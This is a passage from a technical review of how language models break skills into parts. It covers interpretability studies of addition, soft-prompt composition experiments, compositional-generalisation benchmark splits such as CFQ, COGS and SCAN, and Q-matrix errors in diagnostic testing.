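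An evaluator might see a four-number sum as three ordinary additions. Without an example in the prompt, Gemma answered 96.5% of two-number sums entirely correctly, so multiplying that rate across three additions predicts 0.965³, or about 90%, for four numbers. Gemma got only 37.6% right. The carry rule can explain only part of this shortfall, because no carry enters the units column, yet Gemma got the units digit right in only 58% of four-number sums. Adding four digits in a column seems to have been a separate difficulty for these models. The researchers suspect that training included too few examples of the longest sums, those of eight to eleven numbers, and the same may be true of four-number sums.

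Where addition divides into separate skills also depends on how a model writes numbers. Llama 3 (8B) writes up to three digits as a single token, so it produces the whole of 402 in one step. It scored at least 99% on all five kinds of sum in the first table, but testing only three-digit numbers misses a harder case. The researchers then gave it six-digit numbers, whose sums take two tokens. For 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, Llama has to write 223 before 016, and the last digit of 223 depends on a carry that starts in the tens column. Accuracy on that digit fell sharply in sums of this kind, but not when the carry started in the hundreds column, one digit ahead.

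### Rival accounts of addition

One-digit lookahead describes which sums models get wrong. Other researchers have tried to describe the mechanism that produces the answers, and they divide it into parts in different ways.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 (8B), add two numbers below 100. They found that each model represents a number partly as a position along a line and partly as positions on several circles, like the hands of several clocks. One hand goes round once every 2 numbers, and the others every 5, 10 and 100. To add 36 and 59, the hand with a period of 10 would start at 6 and move on by 9, which leaves it at 5, the last digit of 95. The hand with a period of 2 would go from even to odd.

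To test whether the models use this arrangement, the researchers replaced the activations for a number with values calculated from the line and the circles. This restored the right answer nearly as well as the original activations did. In GPT-J, they could also trace the process through the layers. Some layers bring the two numbers together, later ones build a representation of the sum, and the last ones turn it into a written answer. The researchers could not isolate the step that moves the hands around the circles. The representation worked less well for some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5.

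A second account is that the model handles each column of digits separately. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for *neurons* (the individual units of calculation within a layer) whose activity depended on the digits in one column. They then copied the activity of the units-column neurons from one sum, 261 + 512 = 773, into another, 347 + 231 = 578. If separate neurons handle the units column, only the last digit of the answer should change, giving 573.

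In Llama 3 (8B), the answer changed in exactly the intended way in 51% of cases for the units column, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates were lower in Llama 3 (70B), at 24%, 15% and 33.5%, but there too, answers with unintended changes to the other digits gained little probability. On average, about 60% of the neurons in the relevant layers of the 8B model belonged to one of these groups, so the groups are not small.

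The model seems to compute carries separately. When the copied activity came from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, the probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582. So copying the activity changed the last digit without adding the carry. The model also used mostly different neurons for addition and subtraction. Among the 100 neurons most specific to a column, the overlap between the two operations averaged between 9% and 20%, depending on the column.

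*Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) divides addition into stages. Yan used probes and the logit lens on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 (8B) to find the layer at which each kind of information became readable. The form of the sum (a + b, b + a or a + a) was readable by layer 14, even for four-digit numbers. The carries and the total became readable at around layer 19, but the separate digits of the answer were not all readable until after about layer 28. The correct answer first became the model's top prediction between layers 23 and 31.

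This order is hard to reconcile with the column account, in which the model computes the digits separately in layers 15 to 24. The two may still be compatible, because a probe detects when information is easy to read, which need not be when the model produces or uses it. The clock account could overlap with both, since a hand with a period of 10 can store a last digit. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues also suggest how the column account could include an earlier theory, in which models add using a loose collection of rules of thumb. For instance, a neuron that responds to answers between 900 and 999 might be part of the mechanism for the hundreds column. The two pathways that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit, resemble parts of several of these accounts.

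Even if all the accounts are partly right, they would give an evaluator different lists of skills. One list would have an entry for each column plus one for carries, while another would have an entry for each clock hand. All three groups examined some version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, so differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement. Their methods probably matter more. Researchers tend to find the structure their method looks for, such as columns when they sort neurons by column or circles when they fit circles to the activations. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the clocks may be only one of several methods a model uses at once, and they found weaker evidence for clocks in Llama than in the other two models they studied.

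The models in these studies are small, old or both. GPT-J dates from 2021, and most of the others came out in 2023 or 2024. The newest, Qwen3-8B, solved only 83% of Yan's sums, which used numbers of one to six digits. The lookahead paper does not establish whether larger models look further ahead. Current models are much better at arithmetic, and they can write out the carries or use a calculator, so they don't need to guess. The studies are evidence that a model can divide a skill this familiar into parts that no one would have thought to list, but we can't infer from them how a current model divides it.

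### Skills installed one at a time

Nobody knows in advance which units an ordinary model has learned, so evaluators have no known answer to check a proposed division against. Some researchers have avoided this problem by installing the skills themselves.

The experiments use *soft prompts*, which are blocks of embeddings (lists of numbers) that do not correspond to any words. Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts only the numbers in a block, until the model performs the desired task whenever that block appears in its prompt. The experimenter therefore knows exactly which numbers were added for each skill and can move, remove or replace them.

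Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026), in *Skill Neologisms*, used soft prompts to teach a model skills that it could combine. They first trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on seven operations on strings of digits, such as sorting the digits, reversing them or adding 1 to each. They then froze the weights and trained a block of 20 embeddings for each of two new operations, one that moves the last digit to the front and one that replaces even digits with 1 and odd digits with 0. The training examples mixed the new operation with up to two old ones, and always left out one old operation for testing.

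The blocks often worked with the operation left out of their training. Averaged over the choices of that operation, the model solved 72% of pairs that involved moving the last digit and 85% of pairs that involved replacing even and odd digits. But when the researchers trained the even-and-odd block only on its own, without any old operations, its accuracy on held-out pairs averaged 36% and varied widely with the choice of operation, even though an evaluator would give both versions of the block the same name.

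The two new blocks, though trained separately, could also work together. They did much better than the same model given up to 100 worked examples of each operation. A test with ordinary language gave a similar result. The researchers trained one block for *modus ponens* (if A then B; A; therefore B) and another for statistical syllogism, which applies a generalisation about most members of a group to one of them. Llama 3.2 (3B) could then write short texts that contained both kinds of argument, with a high success rate as graded by GPT-5.

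*When Skills Fail to Compose* (November 2026) repeated the digit experiment, in which researchers install two skills separately, check that each works, and test whether the model can combine them. It scored the two orders separately. The correct answer is the same in either order, since moving a digit and then replacing it gives the same string as replacing it and then moving it. In three repetitions, accuracy was between 12.5% and 13.6% when the block for moving the last digit came first, and between 44% and 90% when it came second. The combined scores were in line with those Berthon and colleagues had reported. Their average had mixed a fairly reliable order with one that usually failed, so their result supports held-out combination tests less than it first appeared to.

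The later study tested many more pairs, built from six operations: moving the last digit to the front, moving the first digit to the end, swapping neighbouring digits, replacing each digit with its remainder after division by 3, replacing each digit d with 9 − d, and the even-and-odd replacement. For example, moving the first digit of 26647378 to the end gives 66473782, and swapping neighbours then gives 66747328. The six operations form 27 ordered pairs, excluding those that cancel out or whose second step has no visible effect. The researchers trained three versions of each block in each of four models, alongside old operations but never with another new block.

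Each pair was tested in two ways. The first uses a single call, in which the prompt contains both blocks and the model immediately gives the final answer. The second uses two calls. The model applies the first operation and writes out the result in one call, then applies the second operation to that result in the next.

| Model | Accuracy in one call | Accuracy over two calls |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5B) | 6.4% | 100% |
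| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | 1.3% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 0.9% | 88.2% |
| Gemma 3 (1B) | 2.7% | 100% |

Nearly all the blocks worked well on their own. The product of their separate accuracies was 100% in three of the models and 88.5% in the 7B model, mainly because one of its blocks had failed to learn its operation. Using that product to predict the blocks' combined accuracy would have given a figure more than 85 percentage points too high in every case. The researchers found a similar gap when they trained blocks to edit names and totals in short records, where accuracy was at most 7.6% in one call and at least 99% over two.

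Two calls give the model both more computation and a written intermediate result, so the comparison does not show which of these it needs. Each block did work with the old operations it had appeared with in training, with a median accuracy of 100% in both orders. In the 1.5B model, however, about a quarter of cases fell below 90% when the old operation came first. The model could evidently perform two operations in one call, but whether it did depended on the pair.

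Part of the problem was that the blocks were sensitive to position. When the researchers left a gap of 20 positions between a block and the digits it was supposed to change, without adding any text or embeddings, the block lost most of its effect in 63 of 66 cases. They then retrained the blocks with random filler in the prompts so that the blocks would tolerate interruptions. In the 0.5B model, the new blocks still worked after 20 random embeddings were inserted, but the median accuracy for pairs of blocks was still only 0.3%. A trained partner therefore did more harm than filler of the same length. The evidence for this is good in the two smaller Qwen models and mixed in the other two, where random filler often did damage as well.

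### Replacing a block with another for the same operation

The researchers next tried to make the blocks compatible by retraining each skill alongside other learned blocks, which they kept fixed. They left some operations out of this training. Each skill then worked well with the blocks it had been trained with, but not at all with the operations left out.

In their most revealing test, which came after this, they replaced a partner that a skill had been trained with by a separately learned block for the same operation. The replacement had started from the same initial values and gone through the same kind of training, but with different randomly chosen examples. Each replacement scored at least 90% on its own.

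| Partner block | Qwen2.5 (0.5B) | Qwen2.5 (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|
| The block used in training | 98.0% | 95.3% |
| A separately learned block for the same operation | 12.7% | 0.5% |
| A block for an operation held back from training | 0% | 0% |

These are median accuracies over the 27 pairs. A skill list would count the original partner and its replacement as one skill, and testing each alone would support that. But they behaved like different skills when each was combined with another skill. In the larger model, accuracy with a new block for a familiar operation was hardly higher than with a block for an operation the skill had never been paired with.

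This result shows that two learned mechanisms can do the same job equally well alone without being interchangeable. Each prompt contained only one version of the partner, so this is not quite a divided primitive inside a single model. A single model could have the same problem if it had learned one operation separately in two contexts, like the network Kumar and colleagues imagine. A tester who checked the skill in one context might then measure a mechanism that the combination does not use.

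The researchers also compared two versions of string reversal, one of the old operations. They trained a new block to reverse strings in the 1.5B model, and it scored 100% alone on strings of the length used in the test. When a prompt placed the old reversal before one of the six new skills, the model solved 98% to 100% of the problems. When the learned block replaced the old reversal, the model solved at most 4% for five of the six skills. This doesn't show that learned blocks inherently combine less well with other skills, because training had combined these skills with the old reversal but never with the new one.

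Familiarity would explain many of these results, but not quite all. The learned reversal block also worked with adding 1 to each digit, an old operation left out of the block's own training, with at least 98% accuracy. The researchers could not find the mechanism. Copying activations from successful runs into failing ones restored the right answer in 19 of 30 cases in the three smaller models, but no single location or small group of components accounted for the failures in general.

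Retraining a block to repair a failing pair changed it as one piece, but not in a helpful way. An improvement in one combination could destroy the skill elsewhere, and did not carry over to other combinations. When the researchers retrained one block of a pair on eight examples of the combined task, the pair improved, but the retrained skill had a median accuracy of only 1% to 23% when used alone. Adding examples of the original task kept that accuracy at 89% to 99%. In the 0.5B model, a larger repair that also included original-task examples reached 90% on the pairs in its training but only 10% with a new partner.

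### What artificial skills can show

All of this evidence comes from small models and simple tasks. The researchers ran the replacement test only after seeing earlier results, and it covered just two models and two sets of replacement blocks. The drop is so large that chance is unlikely to explain it, but nobody knows how often ordinary skills behave this way.

A bigger concern is that ordinary models do not acquire skills this way. In normal training, every weight can change, and the model meets each skill mixed with many others. A soft prompt can only use the machinery the model already has. Berthon and colleagues note that it can teach a new task only if the task is similar enough to what the model learned in pretraining, because the weights must already contain the parts needed to solve it. A block may therefore be closer to an unusual instruction that happens to produce the right behaviour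 than to a new skill. Two such instructions could interfere for reasons unrelated to how a model organises the skills it learned normally. The easy success with old operations is consistent with this, since the model had learned those together and through its own weights.

Written instructions partly test whether soft prompts cause the failure. For the record-editing tasks, *When Skills Fail to Compose* replaced the soft prompts with short documents that described each skill and gave two worked examples. In the 7B model, when the two skills changed different parts of the record, such as the name and the total, accuracy in one call averaged 3.8 points lower than over two calls, compared with 97.8 points lower with soft prompts. When both skills changed the total, so that the order mattered, the gap with documents was still 62.7 points. The documents also gave the model information that the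 soft prompts did not, so the improvement can't be attributed to wording alone. But much of the failure clearly comes from soft prompts, and the harder part, where one operation has to act on the result of another, remains without them.

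## What the mismatch does to the split

Designers count the parts on their own list to check that the tasks they hold back are new only in how those parts are combined. If the model works with different units, the split may hold back something other than new combinations, and designers can't detect this from their counts.

Researchers have studied this mainly with small networks trained from scratch and with pretrained models from around 2019. These models' scores don't indicate what current models can do, but they show how strongly a result can depend on the split.

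### Measuring how new a combination is

*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard measure. It calls the parts *atoms* and the combinations *compounds*. In its example, a network trains on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then is tested on "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" and "Who produced Inception?" Each name, verb and question pattern is equally common in the training and test sets, but they are combined differently.

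To measure this, they calculate what share of the training set and of the test set each atom or compound makes up. They then compute how much the two sets of shares overlap and subtract the overlap from 1:

Atom divergence = 1 − Σ pₖ^0.5 × qₖ^0.5

Compound divergence = 1 − Σ pₖ^0.1 × qₖ^0.9

Here pₖ is the share of item k in the training set, qₖ is its share in the test set, and the sum runs over all atoms or all compounds. Both measures are 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sets have no items in common.

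The exponents differ because Keysers and colleagues want atoms to be equally common in the training and test sets, but for compounds they care mostly about whether training contained them at all. If an item makes up 10% of both sets and its share of training then falls to 1%, its contribution to the overlap drops by 68% under the atom formula but only by 21% under the compound formula. If it disappears from training, it contributes nothing under either formula.

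On this account, a good split has an atom divergence of at most 0.02 and the highest compound divergence the designer can reach. Keysers and colleagues built such splits, with compound divergences of up to about 0.7, for CFQ, a set of 239,357 questions that a network has to translate into database queries. Most of the questions are about films and the people who make them. Three types of network scored above 95% when the questions were split at random and below 20% on the most divergent splits. Compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, and differences in length for 11% to 22%.

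The formulas need a list of atoms. Keysers and colleagues had one because they wrote the 443 rules that generate the questions, and they tried to make each rule "truly atomic", meaning that it works the same way wherever it applies. Van Zee (2020), a member of the team, explains in a blog post that the method assumes the designer understands how the examples are generated. The designers of CFQ certainly did, but knowing which rules produced the questions does not tell them what units a network forms when it learns from those questions.

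### The same split with different parts

An invented example shows how much the mismatch can affect the split. Suppose a designer lists ten file formats that a model can read and the same ten that it can write, numbered 0 to 9. Converting format i into format j gives 100 tasks, which fill a 10 by 10 grid. The designer holds out the diagonal, where i and j are the same, and trains a model on the other 90 tasks.

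By the designer's list, this split is perfect. Each input format appears in 9 of the 90 training tasks and 1 of the 10 test tasks, which is 10% of each set. Each output format also has the same share in both sets, so atom divergence is 0. No pair of formats appears in both sets, so compound divergence is 1.

Now suppose the network describes each task by the difference i − j and the sum i + j, both modulo 10, so that 0 follows 9. Every test task has a difference of 0, so this value makes up half of the atoms in the test, but it never occurs in training. The only overlap comes from the five even sums, because odd sums don't occur in the test. Each even sum makes up 10% of the atoms in the test and 4.4% in training. The overlap is 5 × √(0.1 × 0.044), or 0.33, so atom divergence is 0.67, more than thirty times the limit.

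Compound divergence is still 1, because every test task includes the unseen value. A designer who checked only the compounds would therefore not notice that the test now concerns an unseen part. A difference of 0 means the file should stay as it is, and a network that has only ever converted files may fail because it never learned to leave one alone. That failure would be little evidence of how well it combines skills.

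The sum and difference do not always identify a single task, since converting 0 to 0 and converting 5 to 5 give the same two values. The second row of the table shows that the problem does not depend on this ambiguity.

| Units the network uses | Atom divergence | What is new in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Input format and output format (the designer's list) | 0 | Only the pairings |
| Input format and difference | 0.50 | The difference 0, in every task |
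| Sum and difference | 0.67 | The difference 0, in every task |
| One merged unit for each pair | 1 | Every unit |

### Parts hidden in the notation

Something very like the unseen difference has happened in COGS, a real benchmark. Networks have to write logical formulas that name each variable after the position of a word in the sentence. In "A cat rolled Lina", "cat" is word 1, counting from zero, so the formula contains cat(x_1).

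COGS also tests whether a network can handle more deeply nested sentences than it has seen, such as "Noah knew that Emma said that John saw that the cat painted". The designers treat this as a new arrangement of familiar clauses, but deeper nesting makes sentences longer, and longer sentences need higher numbers. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) points out that if the highest number in training is 47, the number 48 first appears in the test, when its embedding is still random. The test therefore requires a part that the network has had no chance to learn.

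To separate the two difficulties, Wu and colleagues joined existing training sentences end to end, which gave the network practice with high numbers but not with deeper nesting. Accuracy on the nested sentences had been close to zero for one kind of nesting and below 10% for the other. With the joined sentences, it rose well above the best published results.

Even trivial notation can affect a model's accuracy. The letter and underscore in x_1 are redundant, since the number alone identifies the variable. When Wu and colleagues removed them, a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) improved from 62.4% to 81.1% accuracy on one of the tests with names. The sentences, their meanings and the held-out combinations had not changed. Wu and colleagues used these findings to build ReCOGS, a revised benchmark that drops the redundant symbols and gives variables random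 numbers.

### Two tests that look alike

Even without such accidents, two held-out combinations that look equally new to a designer can be very different for a network. *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks* (Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts, 2025) compares two COGS tasks.

In one task, a name such as Paula appears in training only on its own, paired with its logical form, and the test uses it in sentences such as "Paula painted a cake". In the other, prepositional phrases appear in training only as part of the object, as in "Emma ate the cake on the table", and the test moves them to the subject, as in "The cake on the table burned". Both tasks seem to put a familiar part in a new place, but a small transformer scored 0.98 on the first and 0.00 on the second.

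Jabbar and colleagues argue that the first task requires only one inference, that Paula is a name. The training data contains plenty of other names as subjects and objects, so a network that makes this inference can treat Paula like the others. No similar inference solves the second task, because no subject in the training data contains a prepositional phrase. A rule that allows these phrases in any noun phrase and a rule that allows them only in objects fit the data equally well. Real languages have restrictions like this. English allows "the cat is asleep" but not "the asleep cat", so a learner who had met "asleep" only after "is" would be wrong to assume that it can go anywhere an adjective can.

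The researchers tested this explanation by changing the training data of ReCOGS.

| Change to the training data | What the test requires | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Give Paula a logical form like a verb's | Paula as subject | 0.92 → 0.03 |
| Give Paula a logical form like a verb's | Paula as object | 0.81 → 0.19 |
| Remove all names from subjects | Paula as subject | 0.92 → 0.22 |
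| Add subjects containing phrases with "beside" | Prepositional phrases in subjects | 0.04 → 0.87 |

The first change removes the clue that Paula is a name, which makes the easy task nearly impossible. The change in the third row makes the easy task resemble the hard one, and the last change does the reverse. A pretrained model, T5-base, scored 0.76 on the hard task after training on the unchanged ReCOGS data, presumably because the ordinary text it was pretrained on contained many subjects with prepositional phrases.

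COGS treats "noun phrase" as a single primitive that can serve as subject or object. Jabbar and colleagues raise the possibility that a network instead learns a divided primitive, with one category for subjects and another for objects. "The cake on the table" as a subject would then be a kind of phrase the network had never learned, rather than a familiar one in a new place.

Nobody has found the two categories inside these networks, so the evidence for them is indirect. In a separate experiment, Jabbar and colleagues trained a small network on the sentences alone, without logical forms. It gave prepositions a far lower probability in subjects than in objects, with an average surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability) of 5.35 against 0.89. This suggests that the difficulty begins with reading the sentence, before translation. However, earlier work by Yao and Koller used probes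 to argue that networks represent the structure when reading the sentence but fail to use it when writing the answer.

### Whether the hard task is fair

Jabbar and colleagues conclude that the hard task is not well-posed, because the training data does not determine the right answer. Kim and Smolensky had defended tasks of this kind a year earlier, in 2024, by giving a similar one to people.

As Jabbar and colleagues describe it, English speakers learned an invented language in which the verb comes first and adjectives follow nouns. They watched videos paired with sentences in which adjectives described only the object. When they then had to describe scenes that called for an adjective on the subject, they chose the expected word order significantly more often than chance. Because they might have been copying English, which allows adjectives on subjects, a second experiment used a type of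 meaning, describing the result of an action, that English does not let speakers attach to the subject in this way. Participants again extended the pattern. Kim and Smolensky argue that if people can do this from so little evidence, it is fair to expect it of a network.

Jabbar and colleagues reply that adults have used language for years before the experiment, so a pretrained model would be a better comparison than a network trained from scratch. They also question the second experiment, because participants who seemed to be describing a result may have meant only "the broken circle hit the triangle", which is ordinary English.

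The first reply seems more important here. An adult already treats subjects and objects as the same kind of phrase, which is the primitive on the designers' list. The human results are good evidence that the task is fair to a learner with that primitive, but they don't show that it is fair to a network that hasn't formed it yet.

### Teaching the network the designer's categories

If a missing category causes the failure, helping a network form that category should fix it, even if the training data never includes the held-out combination. Two groups have tested this prediction.

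The first used SCAN, in which a network turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In one of its tests, "jump" appears in training only by itself, much as Paula does in COGS. Standard networks scored near zero on this test. In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) noticed that the training data has only three other verbs that behave like "jump". When they added more verbs with the same grammar, without enlarging the training set or changing the test, accuracy became nearly perfect.

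As the number of verbs grew, the network's embedding of "jump" moved closer to those of the other verbs. This suggests that the original networks had failed to recognise "jump" as a verb, not that they were unable to combine a verb with "twice". But the networks still did badly when most of the new verbs appeared in only one or a few different commands.

Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, applied the same idea to the hard COGS task. They added other kinds of noun phrase to the training data but never a subject with a prepositional phrase. Each row of the table includes the additions in the rows above it.

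| Noun phrases in the training data | Accuracy on prepositional phrases in subjects |
|---|---|
| Simple phrases, with prepositional phrases only in objects | 1.7% |
| + phrases such as "eating a bone" in subjects | 6.2% |
| + the same phrases in objects | 16.8% |
| + adjectives | 26.0% |
| + relative clauses, such as "that walked" | 55.4% |
| + plurals | 69.3% |
| + new verb tenses | 73.3% |
| + two invented kinds of phrase | 92.4% |

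The improvement seems to have come from seeing many kinds of phrase in both subject and object position, which makes it easier to infer that anything that can be an object can also be a subject. The extra data does not explain it, since the first row already includes 60% more sentences of the original kinds. New verb tenses, which add variety but no new kinds of noun phrase, made a difference well within the variation between training runs.

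These results also weaken Wu and colleagues' earlier explanation for the network's failure on the hard task. They suggested that it failed mostly because of how COGS numbers its variables, since it had never seen a prepositional phrase with the low numbers that belong to subjects. In their experiments, accuracy rose from 0% to 20.5% when they moved some objects to the front of the sentence and added filler words such as "um". It also rose when they added phrases like "painting the spaceship" to subjects and objects. Moisio and colleagues repeated the last experiment and got 32%. But when they kept the new phrases only in subjects, where they should help most with the numbering, accuracy fell to 0.2%. The numbering has some effect, but the missing category seems to matter more.

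Moisio and colleagues argue that Jabbar and colleagues' standard of fairness is too strict. The standard builds on a 2019 definition that requires the training data to include each operation applied to every kind of input used with it in the test. Moisio and colleagues' networks learned the hard task without such examples. The two groups disagree more about the meaning of "fair" than about the networks, since in both sets of experiments success depended on evidence that subjects and objects belong together.

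The benefits of variety are limited. The last step relied on invented phrases, and results in the middle of the table had standard deviations of up to 18 percentage points between training runs. On SLOG, a benchmark with more tests of this type, the various changes raised average accuracy only from 27.7% to 47.7%, and one task improved only from 0.0% to 1.8%. Still, the score on the same held-out combination was about 2% or 92%, depending on what else was in the training data. A designer who had tried only the first training set could easily have concluded that transformers cannot combine structures.

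### Predicting which items will be hard

Compound divergence gives one number for a whole split, although some items may be much harder than others. In *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard*, Bogin, Gupta and Berant (2022) compared four pretrained models item by item. They trained the models to turn sentences into small programs, using splits of five datasets in which no test program appeared in training. All four models succeeded or all four failed on 75% to 87% of the items, depending on the dataset. If their errors had been unrelated, the range would have been 16% to 57%. Difficulty therefore seems to depend mostly on the item and the training data, at least for models as similar as these.

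Their explanation is that an item is hard if its program contains a small group of neighbouring functions that never occurred together in training. In one example, the program had to place "exists" directly inside "or". The models had seen both functions, but not in this arrangement, and all four went wrong exactly where "exists" should have come.

An unseen group does less harm if the training data has a similar one. Bogin and colleagues count two functions as similar if they tend to appear next to the same other functions. A new item with "exists" inside "or" should be easier if "most" is used much like "exists" and has appeared inside "or" in training. Their rule gives each item the score of its least familiar group. Given a random solved item and a random failed item, the best version of the rule ranks the solved one as easier 78% to 93% of the time, depending on the dataset.

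The researchers then used the rule to make splits harder. On COVR, an artificial dataset, the models averaged 95% accuracy on ordinary splits of this kind. Accuracy fell to 20% when the researchers held out a group of functions and all similar groups, but was 93% when they left half of the similar groups in the training data. The designer would describe all three tests the same way, as familiar functions in unseen arrangements.

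The rule also predicted the average accuracy on a whole split better than compound divergence did, with correlations of 0.79 against 0.36 on COVR and 0.84 against 0.60 on Overnight, another dataset. The comparison used a looser form of compound divergence, introduced in *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020), which requires only that each atom appear at least once in training. The similarity score may help because it roughly estimates, from the training data alone, which functions a network will treat as interchangeable. But the rule still describes programs in the designer's notation, and it worked less well on sentences written by people than on those generated by a grammar.

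Moisio and colleagues found a more basic problem with compound divergence. In their experiments with variants of SCAN, accuracy rose with compound divergence (correlations between 0.89 and 0.96), the opposite of what Keysers and colleagues had found. Moisio and colleagues kept the test the same and increased the divergence by adding new verbs and structures to the training data. These additions made the training data less like the test but also helped the network form the right categories. Atom divergence rose too, so these splits are not balanced as Keysers and colleagues recommend. Even so, a high compound divergence can mean either that the test is harder for the network or that the training data prepares it better.

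### Whether benchmarks agree

If splits of this kind all measured a general ability to recombine familiar parts, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) tested this in *The Validity of Evaluation Results* with 18 splits of four datasets, including SCAN and COGS. They compared how the splits ranked six types of model, two of them pretrained, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two splits give the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

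Model rankings from two different splits had an average correlation of 0.22. They agreed on which of two models was better about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits reached 0.7, the researchers' threshold for high agreement. Noise explains some of the disagreement, but not most of it. With six models, reversing the order of one pair changes the correlation by 0.13, and even repeated training runs on the same split had a correlation of only 0.76.

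Splits of different datasets made by the same method agreed at 0.32 on average, slightly less than splits of the same dataset made by different methods (0.38). Splits that tested whether models could handle longer examples than those in training agreed at only 0.16 across datasets. The two pretrained models, T5 and BART, scored similarly on the held-out combinations in COGS (83% and 79%), but on the "jump" test in SCAN, T5 scored 95% and BART 0.4%.

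These results would make sense if each split withheld different parts from different models, but Sun and colleagues did not examine the models' units, and the datasets also differ in task and vocabulary. In their most controlled comparison, they changed only the vocabulary, replacing words in one SCAN split with random strings while keeping the structure of every held-out combination. The agreement between the new and original rankings of the models was only 0.23 to 0.29, about the same as between rankings from two splits chosen at random. Part of this effect probably comes from pretraining, since the pretrained models lost much more accuracy than the others.

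## What a wrong list of skills does to measured skills: results from educational testing

A wrong list of skills can also distort the scores for each skill. Educational researchers have studied this problem for decades. They try to work out which skills a student lacks from the student's right and wrong answers, so they need to know which skills each question requires. They can measure the distortion from a wrong list by simulating students, because they set the simulated students' skills and can compare the scores against them.

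### Slips and guesses

The list usually takes the form of a *Q-matrix*, which the psychometrician Kikumi Tatsuoka introduced in 1983. It has a row for each question and a column for each skill, with a 1 where the question needs the skill and a 0 where it doesn't. The rows below come from a much-studied fraction subtraction test with 20 questions and eight skills. Zhang, DeCarlo and Ying (2018) reanalysed it in *Non-identifiability, equivalence classes, and attribute-specific classification in Q-matrix based Cognitive Diagnosis Models*.

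| Question | Separate a whole number from a fraction | Find a common denominator | Subtract numerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6/7 − 4/7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 7/8 − 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 4/5 − 3 2/5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3/4 − 3/8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

One of the simplest and most popular ways to get from answers to skills is the DINA model (short for "deterministic input, noisy 'and' gate"). It gives the probability of a correct answer as:

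P(correct) = (1 − s)^η × g^(1 − η)

Here η is 1 if the student has every skill the Q-matrix lists for the question, and 0 otherwise. The *slip rate*, s, is the chance that a student with all the listed skills gets the question wrong. The *guess rate*, g, is the chance that a student who lacks at least one listed skill gets it right. Each question has its own slip and guess rates.

An invented example shows what a wrong Q-matrix does to these rates. Of 1,000 students, 400 can both find a common denominator and subtract numerators, 300 can only subtract numerators, 100 can only find a common denominator, and 200 can do neither. Every question has a real slip rate of 10% and a real guess rate of 20%.

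The question 3/4 − 3/8 needs both skills. Suppose the evaluator leaves out "find a common denominator". All 700 students who can subtract numerators now seem to have every skill the question needs, but only 420 of them answer correctly (360 of the 400 with both skills and 60 of the other 300). The slip rate therefore appears to be 40%. The guess rate stays at 20%, because the 300 students who can't subtract numerators still lack a skill on the evaluator's list.

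Listing a skill that a question doesn't need has the opposite effect. The question 6/7 − 4/7 needs only subtracting numerators, but suppose the evaluator also lists finding a common denominator. The 300 students who can only subtract numerators now seem to lack a necessary skill, yet 270 of them answer correctly. So do 60 of the 300 who can't subtract numerators. Together, 330 of these 600 students answer correctly, so the guess rate appears to be 55%, while the slip rate stays at 10%.

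Both errors lead to wrong diagnoses. Half of the students can find a common denominator. With the right Q-matrix, a correct answer to 3/4 − 3/8 raises a student's probability of having this skill to 79%, and a wrong answer lowers it to 23%. With the skill left out, the probability only moves to 54% or 46%, so the answer is almost no help in judging whether the student has the skill. When a skill is wrongly added, the error affects 6/7 − 4/7. A student who gets this question wrong has a 23% chance of being able to subtract numerators. With the wrong Q-matrix, this probability is 56%, because the mistake could now be due to the added skill. An evaluator who credits students with any skill they are more likely than not to have would therefore credit this student with being able to subtract numerators.

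These figures assume that the evaluator already knows how common each combination of skills is. In practice, researchers have to estimate this together with the slip and guess rates, so an error on one question can spread to others, but simulations show the same pattern. *The effects of Q-Matrix misspecification on parameter estimates and classification accuracy* (Rupp and Templin, 2008) simulated a test of four independent skills with questions for all 15 possible combinations, then changed one entry in the Q-matrix for each question. This was a severe level of error, since it made a quarter of the entries wrong. Leaving out a skill inflated the question's slip rate, and adding one inflated its guess rate. The analysis often misclassified students whose combination of skills had disappeared from the Q-matrix.

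Smaller errors do less damage but are harder to notice. In simulations by Alagoz Ekici (2012), an overall test of how well DINA fitted the answers rejected the model when at least 5% of the Q-matrix was wrong, but not when the errors were smaller. Checks on individual questions helped find the faulty rows. Testing more students may not make up for a bad list. *Assessing the Performance of Diagnostic Classification Models in Small Sample Contexts* (Oka and Okada, 2021) describes an earlier simulation in which a poorly fitting Q-matrix harmed the diagnoses more than a small number of students did.

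The same reasoning applies to a language model. If a model handles one primitive with several units, some questions will need a unit that the list leaves out. For instance, Mistral-7B often got the first digit of a sum wrong when the tens digits added up to 9. An evaluator with a single column for addition would mistake this for a high slip rate on certain sums. A merged unit looks like guessing. A model that has learned a direct link from films to their directors' birth years may answer the combined question without being able to name the director, and the evaluator would attribute the correct answer to luck.

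### Skills that a test cannot separate

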